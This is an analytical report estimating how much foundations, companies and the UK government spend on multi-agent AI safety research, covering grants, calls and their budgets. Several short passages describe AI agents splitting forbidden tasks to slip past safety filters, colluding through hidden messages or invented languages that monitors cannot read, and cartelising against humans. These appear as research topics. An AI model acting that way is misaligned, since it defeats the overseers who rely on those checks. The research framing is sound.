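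The best single figure for the foundation depends on its use. The list, which totals $3.7 million, is better for classifying awards by the agents, principals and purpose tests. The accounts are more complete for the period they cover, because they include about £350,000 of fellowships and other support that the list leaves out. Adding the two totals would count 13 grants twice.

### Did money or good proposals run short?

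In 2024 the foundation received just over 350 applications for research grants and funded three, under 1%. It had asked for revisions to two more, worth about £170,000 together. At the end of the year it had £3.96 million in the bank. The foundation seems to have had plenty of money and little to spend it on, which would weaken the claim that the field is short of funds.

The cash figure overstates what was available, because the foundation owed £1.29 million, most of it probably to grantees. Its free funds were £2.72 million. Its policy was to keep at least three months' operating costs, about £150,000, in reserve, and the trustees described the reserves as "way in excess" of that. The three research grants averaged £219,000, so the free funds would have covered twelve more of that size.

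It is fairer to compare the foundation's spending with its plan for the year than with its bank balance. In the 2023 accounts, the trustees expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research funding in 2024, "depending on the availability of high quality proposals" that fitted the charity's mission. They gave this figure as the total in a paragraph that also discussed fellowships, contests and minor grants, so the matching figure is the £1,028,238 rather than the £657,000. On that basis, the foundation spent 65 per cent of the planned amount, not 42 per cent. The shortfall was about £540,000, which is two or three grants of average size.

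The foundation had less money to spare in 2024 than its acceptance rate suggests. Funding just six more proposals of average size would have put it over its plan and forced it to draw on its reserves, and with thirteen more it would have run out of money. Money did not limit its grants that year, but it would have if 5 per cent of applicants had met the foundation's standard instead of 1 per cent.

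The 2023 figures support the same conclusion. The foundation made £1.81 million in grants that year, well above its target. The accounts give the target as "USD £1.18 million", which leaves the currency unclear, but the grants exceeded it in either dollars or pounds. The foundation was willing to spend well beyond its plan when it had proposals it wanted to fund.

What went wrong in 2024, then? The foundation has not published a breakdown of its reasons for rejecting applications, though its remedies suggest that many of them did not fit. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), it announced changes meant to increase the number and impact of the proposals it funded, and to deal with problems that applicants and reviewers had raised. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists the main ones:

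- a more specific description of the research it wanted, with more detailed guidelines;
- a first stage with short applications, after which only the best applicants would write a full proposal;
- a separate track for early-career researchers.

None of these changes would help a funder that lacked money. But a two-stage process does save work, and the foundation may have been short-staffed. It had an average of six employees in 2024 and relied on volunteer experts for reviews. It had also lowered the threshold for trustee approval from grants above £200,000 to grants above £50,000, so all three of that year's awards had to go to the board. The two revision requests still open in December are a sign that slow or overstretched reviewing could have kept some good proposals from being funded in time.

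The terms of the next call don't suggest that the foundation was rationing money. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a university notice, reports that the foundation set no upper limit on how much applicants could request. The minimum was £10,000, and the maximum length was two years.

The Cooperative AI Foundation made at least seven grants in 2025 by July, compared with three in all of 2024. That count includes three published grants and four that were unpublished at the time. The three published grants average about $65,000, compared with $285,000 for the 2024 grants, so whether total funding also rose depends on the size of the other four. One of the three, 639,830 kronor to Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University for measuring AI systems' ability to coerce, was the first on the early-career track.

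The fellowships are evidence that good candidates were not scarce everywhere. The foundation received 150 applications for its first cohort and, after a first reading, judged 30 per cent of them, about 45, relevant and of high quality. It fully funded eight. Closer review would have ruled out some of the other 37, but the fellowship still had more promising applicants than funded places, in the same year that the foundation left part of its budget unspent.

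The second cohort was even more selective, with 14 fellows from 240 applications. The foundation reports a 35 per cent increase in applications, but its own figure of 150 for the year before implies 60 per cent. It also says the fellows who receive living expenses are in the top 1 per cent of applicants, which, taken literally, means two or three people. If so, the foundation fully funded fewer students even as more applied.

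A shortage of good proposals can also be a delayed effect of a shortage of money. Someone who leads a research group today began a doctorate perhaps ten years ago, when hardly anyone was paying for work on cooperation between AI agents. A funder arriving in 2021 with $15 million would find few research leaders in this field, so paying for students is a reasonable response. The low acceptance rate therefore does not refute the claim of neglect, but it does undermine the belief that a larger budget for the same kind of call would have produced proportionally more research in 2024.

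"Good" here also means good by the foundation's standard. A funder with a lower bar, or a different idea of what matters, might have found twenty projects worth supporting among the same 350. Readers cannot check this from the public record because the foundation does not publish rejected applications or the amounts requested.

Money may become a tighter limit from 2027. If the four-year commitment runs from 2023 to 2026, its last instalment is due this year. The donor still has funds, and EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million across all causes. Jesse Clifton, one of the donor's grantmaking officers, joined the foundation's board in June 2025. But the foundation has begun to look for other backers. It launched the $10 million joint call with three partners in June 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026),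 gave its first chief executive the task of "building a diversified funding base". In *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in September that Brigit Goebelbecker, then at the UK AI Security Institute, would start in the post in October.

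## Counting calls for proposals from foundations and companies

Since 2023, two private calls for proposals have been specifically for multi-agent work and listed a budget. The joint call of June 2026 offers up to $10 million, and the Foresight Institute's call on multi-agent security lists $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year. Neither figure can count toward a total of awards, because the first is a maximum and the second also covers three other subjects.

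### The joint call of June 2026

Google DeepMind announced the call in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) on 11 June, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, and with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 in the lower tier, or $300,000 to $1 million in the upper tier, for projects lasting one to two years. Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply by 8 August. Companies could join a team but not lead it.

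The call has four research areas:

- Sandboxes and testbeds: realistic simulations, such as virtual marketplaces, in which many agents with tools, memory and budgets deal with each other over long periods.
- The science of agent networks: how groups of agents gain abilities, or fail, in ways that their members do not. For example, a group might split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts so that no single agent's safety filter catches it.
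- Agent infrastructure: stress tests of the systems that handle agents' identities, reputations and commitments. Reputation is hard to manage when the owner of a distrusted agent can simply copy it under a new name.
- Oversight and control: ways to detect collusion, trace a failure back to the agent that caused it, and slow down a network that has become unstable.

Schmidt Sciences puts particular weight on the testbeds, because without them results in the other three areas are hard to compare.

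Most awards should pass the agents, principals and purpose tests, because the call excludes single-agent safety and tools for human cooperation. Exceptions are most likely in the infrastructure area, where a project might only protect a communication protocol from attackers, which is agent security.

The partners expected to name the winners in autumn 2026. As of 26 October, the Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced any awards on its blog, where the latest post was from 9 September. Until a list of winners appears, the call's $10 million counts toward total call ceilings but not total awards.

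The partners' announcements don't include how much each is contributing. Under the terms of the call, which Schmidt Sciences administers, "the specific party or parties" funding a project may attach their own conditions to it. Different partners may therefore pay for different projects, and outsiders can't assume that each contributed a fifth. Google.org's part is particularly unclear because the terms list it as one of five organisations behind the call, while the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists it only as a supporter. Its money could be a separate contribution or the source of DeepMind's.

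Joint funders can publish how much each of them contributes. In February 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that OpenAI was providing £5.6 million of the more than £27 million in the Alignment Project, a general alignment fund.

### What the ceiling could buy

$10 million would pay for 33 grants if every winner received the lower tier's maximum, or 10 if every winner received the upper tier's. Actual awards will probably fall between those cases, and many will be smaller than the maximum.

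An earlier Schmidt Sciences call gives some idea of how far awards fall below the maximum. Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that 19 studies, chosen from more than 300 applicants, would each receive up to $200,000. Dividing $3 million by 19 gives an average of about $158,000, or 79 per cent of the maximum.

| Assumption | Grants | Approximate cost |
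|---|---|---|
| All at $1 million | 10 | $10.0 million |
| Money split about equally between the tiers, all at the maximum | 5 upper, 16 lower | $9.8 million |
| All at $300,000 | 33 | $9.9 million |
| All in the lower tier, at 79% of the maximum | 42 | $10.0 million |

Even 10 large grants would be a big change for this field, because the ceiling is 2.7 times the $3.7 million total of the 17 grants the Cooperative AI Foundation had published by July 2025. Individual projects would still be modest. Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs, such as administration, at 10 per cent of an award, so a two-year grant of $300,000 would leave at least $135,000 a year for research.

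DeepMind announced "up to" $10m, but the Cooperative AI Foundation left out those words when it headed one of its own pages "$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety". Anyone who copies that heading into a list of grants will record the upper limit as the total.

The partners may award less than the limit, just as the Cooperative AI Foundation spent less than planned in 2024. They also intend to reject work that companies would probably fund anyway, and they can ask a successful team to accept a smaller budget.

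The amount can shrink again after the awards. Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects through a series of one-year gifts and does not guarantee the later ones. It makes exceptions, for example when a university must have several years of money in hand before it can hire a postdoctoral researcher. Suppose Schmidt Sciences funded ten two-year projects at $1 million each, in equal yearly gifts, and then declined to renew two of them. The announcement of winners would have accurately reported $10 million in awards, but researchers would receive only $9 million, with $5 million in the first year and $4 million in the second.

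A funder can also raise its ceiling, as the Alignment Project did when OpenAI, Microsoft and others added money to its budget. Funders normally announce such increases, but they may never disclose that they awarded less than the ceiling.

### Foresight's call on multi-agent security

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit based in San Francisco, asks for three kinds of project under this heading. The first is AI for preventing collusion and manipulation, which is clearly multi-agent safety. The second is "Pareto-preferred coordination agents", which find and enforce deals that benefit some parties and leave none worse off. These projects could belong in either count, depending on whether they mainly aim to prevent harm. The third is AI that helps groups make decisions, which usually belongs only in the wide count.

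Grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000, with no fixed minimum or maximum, and the call has four deadlines a year. According to the call, Foresight awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million annually. Because no other subject is mentioned, a reader could easily take this as the budget for multi-agent security.

Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) gives a total budget of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year for multi-agent work, computer security, neurotechnology, and the automation of research and forecasting. Foresight's call for security proposals, *Secure AI Grant*, gives the same range, so adding the multi-agent and security calls together would count the same money twice, for a total of $9 million to $11 million. An equal split would give multi-agent work about $1.25 million a year, but Foresight doesn't say that it divides the money equally.

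Even the Foresight Institute's overall grant budget appears to have been well above what it paid in 2024. In 2025 it wrote that it planned to "continue to fund ~$5M in grants annually". Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, a web page that reproduces data from the institute's public tax return (Form 990), shows grants of $1,468,345 for 2024 across everything Foresight funded, less than a third of the planned amount.

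Foresight is unlikely to have made firm promises for the rest that it hasn't yet paid. Such promises would normally appear as debts on its balance sheet, and Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026) show total liabilities of only $31,949. However, that figure might not include conditional promises, and Foresight pays some larger grants in instalments that depend on the team reaching milestones.

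Foresight may also have been expanding. Money that donors restricted to particular purposes rose from $412,722 to $4,214,866 during 2024, though the return doesn't show how much of it was for AI safety grants. The 2025 return will be a better test of the $5 million claim.

#### Matching names to sums

The multi-agent call names eight past grantees without saying what any of them received. Three of their organisations also appear in the 2024 tax return:

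| Organisation | Grant in 2024 | Link to Foresight's multi-agent list |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | $77,116 | On the earlier and later versions |
| MATS Research | $70,000 | On the later version only |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $50,000 | On the earlier and later versions |
| **Total** | **$197,116** | |

These matches are suggestive at best, because the return describes each payment only as a "research grant". The match for MATS is the weakest because MATS also appears among the recipients in Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call on several subjects. The $70,000 may therefore have been for something else.

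The largest of the three probably does not pay for multi-agent safety. An earlier version of the Foresight Institute's call includes summaries of the projects, and the one that seems to belong to Convergence Analysis is for a web application. The application helps people run Intelligence Rising, a series of workshops in which government and industry decision-makers explore how AI might develop. Nobody in the project studies how AI agents interact, so it fails the agents test.

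A second project on the list, which examines "embedded agency", fails the same test. Embedded agency is the situation of an AI system that is part of the environment it acts on and might find a way to alter its own workings. Other projects clearly qualify, including one that tests whether agents can collude through hidden messages while an overseer monitors them, and whether they exploit each other in negotiations.

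The return gives only totals for grants to foreign organisations ($596,000) and to individuals ($93,500). Together they make up 47 per cent of the year's grants, and they could include payments to the grantee at the University of Oxford or to the independent researcher on the list. Even if all of this money and all three grants in the table went to projects under the multi-agent heading, the total for 2024 would be about $887,000, or about $810,000 without Convergence Analysis. A grant paid through another organisation could raise either figure, but the return does not show that any particular dollar went to multi-agent safety.

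A careful count should therefore list Foresight's 2024 multi-agent awards as unknown, with a rough upper figure of about $0.8 million for the narrow count. Using the advertised $5 million would overstate them at least sixfold.

The Foresight Institute's newest call, which closed on 31 October 2026, had three strands, one of which included coordination among people and AI systems. The other two covered locally owned computing, and AI for biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. Grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, and earlier in 2026 the institute put the programme's total at around $3 million a year. None of that sum belongs in a list of dedicated calls, because the programme also funds work in other fields.

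### A pilot with names but no sum

Schmidt Sciences also has a smaller pilot programme on how AI agents communicate and coordinate. It has named the leaders of one project but has not published a funding amount. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes work led by Elias Stengel-Eskin at the University of Texas at Austin and Simon Kirby at the University of Edinburgh, with support from the company AE Studio. They built GlossoGen, open-source software for studying whether language model agents develop a private way of communicating.

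In one scenario, an alien falls ill and a stranger must describe its symptoms to a distant doctor, who replies with instructions. The patient gets worse the longer the exchange takes, so the two agents have a reason to invent shorthand. The safety concern is that people who monitor agents by reading their messages could miss collusion if they no longer understood the language.

The project passes the agents and purpose tests, but it is less clear whether it passes the principals test. The doctor and the stranger are separate parties, but the researchers are also interested in teams of agents that work together on one task. The answer won't affect the total until somebody publishes the amount of funding. Until then, the entry should stay blank, because a zero would imply that the work cost nothing.

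Schmidt Sciences had told readers of the pilot's web page to look out for funding opportunities in 2026. It may have meant the joint call, which it describes as part of the same AI Agents programme. If so, some of the pilot's budget and some of the $10 million could come from the same funds.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's own calls are also dedicated, but its accounts already cover them. The accounts also cover its 2023 contest for cooperative agents, in which 117 teams competed for a $10,000 prize pool, according to the foundation. Listing that pool separately could count it twice.

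### Checking the outcome later

Several kinds of records can show what a call eventually funded. The delays below are typical, but some funders may be slower.

| Record | What it usually shows | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's announcement or grant list | Names and project titles, sometimes sums | Weeks to more than a year after the decision |
| Recipient's announcement | The team and often the sum | Weeks to months, if there is one |
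| Form 990 | Sums for named US organisations | Up to about 11 months after the financial year ends |
| British charity accounts | Sums for institutions | Up to 10 months after the financial year ends |
| Acknowledgements in papers | The funder's name, rarely the sum | A year or more after the grant starts |

The first place to look for awards from the joint call is Schmidt Sciences' website, because Schmidt Sciences manages the applications. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant list should show any award the foundation funds, though the list can be months behind. An award from ARIA, the British agency, could appear in *Funded projects*, the online list for its Scaling Trust programme.

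The first announcement may well leave out individual sums. When Schmidt Sciences announced its 19 studies of AI and jobs, it gave a total, a maximum and the researchers' names. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that runs a general safety fund, lists institutions and project titles but not the sum for each. If the joint call's partners also omit the sums but state each winner's tier, a reader can work out the minimum and maximum total. For example, twelve lower-tier and five upper-tier awards would total between $1.5 million and $8.6 million. Only the recipients could narrow that range, so it is worth searching each university's news pages for the project title.

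The name in a tax return may also differ from the name in an announcement. In the joint call, a project shared by several universities normally receives its money through one host institution, which then pays the others, and an independent researcher must find a nonprofit to hold the grant. Searching a Form 990 for the researcher's name might therefore find nothing, although the full amount is listed under the nonprofit's name. The payer's name can be unfamiliar too, because large philanthropies often give through more than one legal entity. The award letter or a paper's acknowledgements may identify which entity paid.

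The date of a payment affects when it becomes visible in a funder's returns. A US charity whose financial year ends in December must file its return by mid-May, or by mid-November if it takes the usual extension. Foresight signed its 2024 return on 13 November 2025. If a joint-call partner with the same financial year pays a winner in December 2026, the payment should appear in a return filed by November 2027. If it pays in January 2027, the payment may not appear until November 2028. With one-year gifts, that return would show only the first instalment.

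The public version of Form 990 also leaves out the names of foreign recipients, which is a gap when a call is open worldwide. Private foundations file Form 990-PF instead, which includes those names. Google DeepMind is a company and files neither, so its share will probably become public only if the partners or the winners disclose it.

The Foresight Institute's tax return is the best check on its yearly total, and the institute posts it on its website. Its audited accounts for 2024 appeared there in March 2026, about 15 months after the year ended. Its grantee pages are updated sooner but may never be complete, since grantees can ask Foresight not to list their projects. Decisions on the call that closed in October 2026 should take about three months, so the first grantees' names could appear in early 2027. The sums will probably not be public until the second half of 2028.

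## Counting government money for agent security

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a budget of £49.8 million for Scaling Trust, a programme on security between AI agents. That is about $63 million at $1.27 to the pound. The Cooperative AI Foundation had published 17 grants by July 2025, and ARIA's budget for the programme is 17 times their total. Of the agreements over £25,000 that ARIA reported signing in the first half of 2026, only one included the programme's name, and it was worth £27,800 and paid for community building.

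### What Scaling Trust pays for

The aim, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), is to build tools with which agents can deal with each other securely while respecting their users' preferences. The programme's thesis, the document in which ARIA explains its reasoning, gives the example of a researcher who checks something about a patient's health record without ever receiving the record. The researcher's agent and the patient's agent would go through four steps:

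1. Each agent turns its user's vague wishes into a security policy, such as "confirm the diagnosis and reveal nothing else".
2. The agents negotiate a joint policy that both sides accept.
3. They choose or design a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages and calculations that enforces the policy.
4. Each agent reports to its user with evidence that the exchange followed the protocol.

ARIA divides the work into three tracks. The tooling track pays for open-source agents and components that carry out one of these steps. The fundamental research track covers mathematical proofs of security, the automatic design of protocols, and ways to verify facts about the physical world, such as whether a sensor reading is genuine. The third track, the Arena, is a competition where teams from anywhere can test agents against each other.

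ARIA plans the Arena as a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy, trading, operating machines and selling real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA is considering one challenge in which each agent holds private data. The agents would earn points for finding what their data have in common, and lose points if any agent learned more than that.

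The initial prize pool is £8 million. ARIA tentatively plans to split £250,000 among the challenges each quarter and award a £1 million grand prize every season. The call's roadmap has quarterly seasons, so a full schedule would cost £1.25 million a quarter and use up the pool during the seventh quarter. If a season instead lasted a year, the pool would last four years, longer than the three-year programme. The prize pool alone therefore doesn't show how much ARIA will pay out in any one year.

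The Arena's start date has also moved. In February 2026, ARIA expected it to be live by the fourth quarter. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), published in March to find a partner to build the Arena, set the launch for October. ARIA now expects it to open in early 2027 and is building it with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. A count of money paid in 2026 should exclude all £8 million.

### What the first call could award

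ARIA opened its first call, for tooling and fundamental research, on 10 February 2026. It gave a planned number of teams and a range of grant sizes for each kind of project. Multiplying the number of teams by the smallest and largest grant sizes gives the lowest and highest totals.

| Kind of project | Teams | Size of each grant | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | 4–6 | £0.2m–£2m | £0.8m | £12.0m |
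| Research centres | 3 | £2m–£3m | £6.0m | £9.0m |
| Smaller research projects | 4–12 | £0.1m–£0.3m | £0.4m | £3.6m |
| **Total** | **11–21** | | **£7.2m** | **£24.6m** |

The totals range from 14 per cent to just under half of the £49.8 million. The three research centres make up £6 million of the lowest total, so it depends heavily on whether ARIA finds centres it wants to fund.

ARIA has earmarked another large part of the budget, about £10 million over three years, for building and running the Arena. This is separate from the prize pool and includes value added tax where it applies. At the standard rate of 20 per cent, as much as £1.7 million could be tax, which would leave £8.3 million for the work. The contract runs for only 12 months at first, with options to extend.

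The prizes appear to be separate from the £10 million. If they are, the Arena and the first call would together use between £25.2 million and £42.6 million, leaving between £7.2 million and £24.6 million for everything else. (This range matches the one for the first call by coincidence.) From mid-2027, ARIA plans to spend more on the most promising teams and to open a separate call to get the tools into use. The remainder may also have to cover ARIA's share of the $10 million joint call, if that money comes from this programme.

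### Nine teams and one small contract

ARIA planned to have every grant from the first call signed by 12 June 2026. Its page of funded projects lists a starting group of nine teams. Seven are in tooling, one more than the planned maximum, and two are in fundamental research, where ARIA had planned at least seven.

If ARIA kept to the grant sizes in its call, the tooling teams will receive between £1.4 million and £14 million in total, and the two research teams will probably receive between £0.2 million and £0.6 million. All nine grants would then total between £1.6 million and £14.6 million. The two research grants could total up to £6 million if both teams are research centres, but that is unlikely because ARIA has since opened a rolling call that still invites proposals for three centres, the full number it planned.

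The nine grants could therefore total much less than £7.2 million, the lowest sum that the terms of the call seemed to allow.

The list of projects gives titles and leaders but no sums. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), a quarterly release, covers expected agreements, signed agreements, and paid invoices, mostly above £25,000. The January to March release has no signed agreement labelled Scaling Trust, and the April to June release has only the £27,800 contract with a company called Milky Way Events. None of the nine grants is listed, so ARIA probably signed them after 30 June, and their sums should appear in the July to September release.

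Anyone checking that release should search for the recipients' names as well as "Scaling Trust", because ARIA labels some agreements with an "opportunity space", its term for a broad field that can contain several programmes. Odd-looking figures are also worth checking. One grant to the University of Oxford, for research on viruses, is listed as "£4,421,2940", which could mean £4.4 million or £44 million.

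The lists of paid invoices are less useful, because they describe most research payments only as "Research Project". Two examples show the problem:

- **Imperial College London** received ten payments between January and March 2026, worth £1.9 million together. One of its researchers led a short project for Scaling Trust that winter, but nothing in the list shows whether any of the ten payments was for it.
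- **Amodo Design**, one of the Arena's builders, received eight payments worth £1.6 million between January and June. The first four, worth almost £1 million, came before ARIA had asked for proposals to build the Arena. No contract for the Arena appears among the agreements signed by June either, so most or all of the £1.6 million was probably for other work.

The Imperial project was one of 14 that ARIA funded between December 2025 and February 2026 to help design the programme. ARIA's page about these projects doesn't list amounts either. Three of the project leaders, Martin Kleppmann, Davide Crapis and Samuele Marro, now lead or jointly lead tooling projects. Each has two separate awards, so a count that removes duplicate names would miss one award for each of them.

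Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, gives the same grant sizes for the rolling call as for the first call, £100,000 to £3 million, and a cut-off date of 31 October 2026. In its pipeline, ARIA estimates the rolling call's value at £10 million across Scaling Trust and another programme, Safeguarded AI. The estimate is not a commitment, and ARIA says it may make no awards in some quarters. Some of this money may also be left over from the first call, so adding the two calls' maximums could count it twice.

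The figures for the programme so far are easy to confuse because they describe different stages of the same budget.

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Programme budget | £49.8m | Everything ARIA plans to spend |
| First call | £7.2m–£24.6m | Planned awards, from the terms of the call |
| Rolling call | £10m | Estimate, shared with Safeguarded AI |
| Building and running the Arena | About £10m | Planned contract, including tax |
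| Prize pool | £8m | Initial maximum |
| First nine teams | £1.6m–£14.6m | Awards, estimated from the grant sizes in the call |
| Agreements signed under the programme's name, January–June 2026 | £27,800 | One contract, not for research |

A total of awards should use the row for the nine teams, marked as an estimate until ARIA's figures replace it. The budget belongs in a separate list of commitments.

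### How much of it is multi-agent safety?

Most of Scaling Trust seems at first to pass the agents, principals and purpose tests. Its agents interact, they represent different users, and the programme is meant to stop them from leaking secrets or being tricked. Someone could reasonably argue that when one agent defrauds another, the harm comes from their interaction, and so count almost the whole programme as multi-agent safety.

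But that kind of protection is agent security, and if it were enough to qualify for the narrow count, there would be no reason to have the separate category. Collusion, conflict and cascading failure can happen even when every agent is secure.

The Arena's planned scoring shows the difference. ARIA intends to rate each agent on utility (how well it completes its task) and security (how well it keeps to its security policy). Suppose two agents run rival shops in the Arena and settle on high prices, as the pricing agents of Fish and colleagues did. Both would score well because they make money for their teams and leak no private data, but their customers would be worse off. Neither of the two main measures would penalise the high prices, though ARIA has not settled the scoring and could design a challenge that does.

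ARIA has also changed the programme since its first thesis. According to the programme's update log, in February 2026 ARIA added "Foundations of Generative Security", research on agents that design their own security protocols, and removed "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar. The other two pillars are now the formal study of AI security and "cyber-physical" security, which uses physical or biological properties to establish trust. For example, a robot might have to prove that it made the part it claims to have made.

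The loss of game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, matters less for multi-agent safety than the name suggests. ARIA kept the old text in an appendix, and most of it is about how machine learning could find nearly optimal strategies in real-world games, which is mainly capabilities research. Only the last of its four questions is about the risks of such a system.

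The changes to the Arena may matter more. In the first version of the thesis, from November 2025, ARIA suggested a challenge in which competing swarms of drones share crowded airspace, and another in which agents compete to steer discussion on a simulated social media site. Both involve harms that good security alone would not prevent. The revised version leaves out both examples, though one of its new examples has rival rescue robots mapping a disaster site while some of them share false information.

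ARIA warns in its thesis that agents trained in cryptography might "collude and cartelise against humans". But it also lists the ability to hide the true nature of communication from overseers among the advantages that AI agents have over people and ordinary software, and it wants researchers to design protocols that use such advantages. Whether a grant on hidden communication counts as multi-agent safety would depend on whether the team was trying to detect it or use it.

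Classifying the nine projects from their titles and short descriptions can only be provisional.

| Project | Subject | Provisional count |
|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | Automatic design of rules for interaction between agents | Wide, possibly narrow |
| Project HAMMER | Unclear from the title; its leader's earlier project was on adversarial games | Wide, doubtful |
| Agentic Security Reasoner | Security of protocols between agents | Wide |
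| Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure | Cryptographic tools | Wide |
| ProtoSage and ProtoBench | Agents that audit cryptographic protocols | Wide |
| Physical Watermarking | Identifying marks in robots' movements | Wide |
| Manufacturing Grounding | Manufacturing data for other teams to use | Wide, doubtful |
| First research team | Whether confidentiality can be built into AI | Wide |
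| Second research team | Models that give checkable proofs with their answers | Wide |

Dovetail is the strongest candidate for the narrow count. Samuele Marro leads it. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes his earlier work for the programme, in which he and his colleagues studied negotiation and contract enforcement between language model agents that don't trust each other. Agents that can bind themselves to a deal can avoid some conflicts, such as the overfishing in the experiments by Piatti and colleagues, where nobody could enforce a limit on catches. Dovetail therefore passes the agents and principals tests. It passes the purpose test only if its main aim is to prevent such failures, and the aim might instead be to make more deals possible.

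A reasonable entry for the first nine teams in the narrow count is therefore zero, with an upper figure of £2 million (4 per cent of the programme's budget) in case Dovetail qualifies and received the largest tooling grant. The Arena could change this judgement more than any single grant, because it could become useful for studying how groups of agents fail. Until ARIA publishes the final challenges and scoring, the Arena's cost belongs in the wide count, marked as doubtful.

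Some of the money might also be counted as interpretability spending. One applicant asked whether the tooling track would cover interpretability tools for monitoring what agents do. ARIA replied that they fall under reporting, the last of the four steps, and would "definitely be important". A grant for such a tool should be labelled as both agent security and interpretability, so that anyone comparing spending on the two fields can see the overlap.

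### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads a second large fund, the Alignment Project. AISI launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, and AISI had announced the first group of grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

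The £27 million is the size of the fund, and the first awards could total less. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said the money was "available" and was supporting some 60 projects, but this doesn't mean those projects would receive all of it. If they did, the average grant would be £450,000, which is within the range of £50,000 to £1 million that AISI gives for grants awarded in 2025.

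The fund, whose backers include Amazon Web Services, also offers recipients free cloud computing and credits for using AI models. If the £27 million includes the value of these credits, it isn't directly comparable with a fund that pays only in cash.

Not all of the fund is government money. The backers that AISI lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, as well as government institutes in Canada and Australia. OpenAI's £5.6 million leaves at most about £21.4 million from governments, and less if the other private backers gave cash. The Canadian and Australian contributions could also appear in those countries' spending records, so a count that adds up programmes country by country should include the fund once, under its own name.

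The fund's stated goals give little reason to expect a large share of its money to go to multi-agent safety. AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Both questions are about misaligned AI, and a researcher can study either with a single agent.

Some projects could still involve several agents. Suppose a company uses one AI model to monitor another, and a team studies whether the two might collude to hide a dangerous action. The project passes the agents and purpose tests, but the company is the only principal, so the grant belongs in the wide count. A grant to study the same kind of collusion between two companies' agents would belong in the narrow count.

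The fund is best treated as a mixed programme, with each of the 60 grants checked against the three tests. Until someone does this, the narrow count should list the fund's amount as "unknown", because including the full £27 million would greatly overstate the field's funding.

AISI's smaller programme, *Strengthening AI Resilience*, should be counted the same way. AISI announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for research on protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI-related risks. Its examples include financial markets, where a study of interacting trading agents could easily be multi-agent safety. Research on how hospitals can safely use a single diagnostic model would belong in neither count.

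### Other countries, and spending that is not a grant

A total based on Scaling Trust and the Alignment Project covers almost nothing outside Britain. It should list the United States, the European Union, Canada and Singapore as "not counted", because leaving them out would suggest that their governments spend nothing.

The US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the Policy Aggregation paper, has a public database that lists the amount and a summary of each grant. A count of US government money could start there, using the grant summaries rather than keywords to pick out relevant awards.

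The wide count excludes two programmes from DARPA, the US military's research agency, because they are general research on cryptography. ARIA's thesis cites the programmes, SIEVE and DPRIVE, as background on techniques that can prove facts about private data or calculate with encrypted data. Agents may one day depend on these techniques, but a DARPA programme should count only if its own description is about AI agents.

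Governments also work on agents in many ways that involve no research grants. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, the US standards agency. When such a body publishes guidance on securing agents, its main expense is usually staff time. Agencies also issue requests for information, which ask companies and researchers for their views but don't pay them to reply. Guidance and these requests can influence the field, but they should not be counted in a total of grants.

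| Government activity | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Grant to a named research team | As an award, after the three tests |
| Contract to build a test platform | Separately from grants, without tax |
| Prize pool | As a ceiling, until there are winners |
| Events and community building | Outside the research total |
| Standards and guidance written by staff | Mention without a sum |
| Request for information | Mention without a sum |

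Some cases don't fit clearly into one row. If a standards agency pays a university to test how agents from different companies interact, the payment is research money even though the result may become a standard. ARIA, a research agency, made its only labelled agreement from the first half of 2026 under a research programme, but the agreement paid for community building, so the correct entry for research in those records is zero.

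## Estimating multi-agent work inside general AI safety funding

General AI safety funders also pay for multi-agent research, but their records often don't identify it. There are six common reasons:

- A mixed programme, such as the Alignment Project, pays for many kinds of safety research under one name.
- An unrestricted grant supports an organisation, which then decides what to work on.
- A fellowship supports a person, whose topic may change after the award.
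- Some recipients use a grant to make grants of their own, so the final project never appears in the first funder's records.
- Some funders publish recipients' names but not the sums.
- AI companies pay their own researchers' salaries, which appear in no grant list.

Estimating the multi-agent part of general AI safety funding, and giving a range, avoids a total that is too low because it leaves out all this money or far too high because it includes whole programmes.

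### Two grants among eleven

The AI Safety Fund publishes enough for a worked example. AI companies and philanthropic donors set it up in October 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced a second cohort of 11 grantees, who had received more than $5 million between them. The announcement gives the title of each project but not its amount. Two titles are plainly multi-agent:

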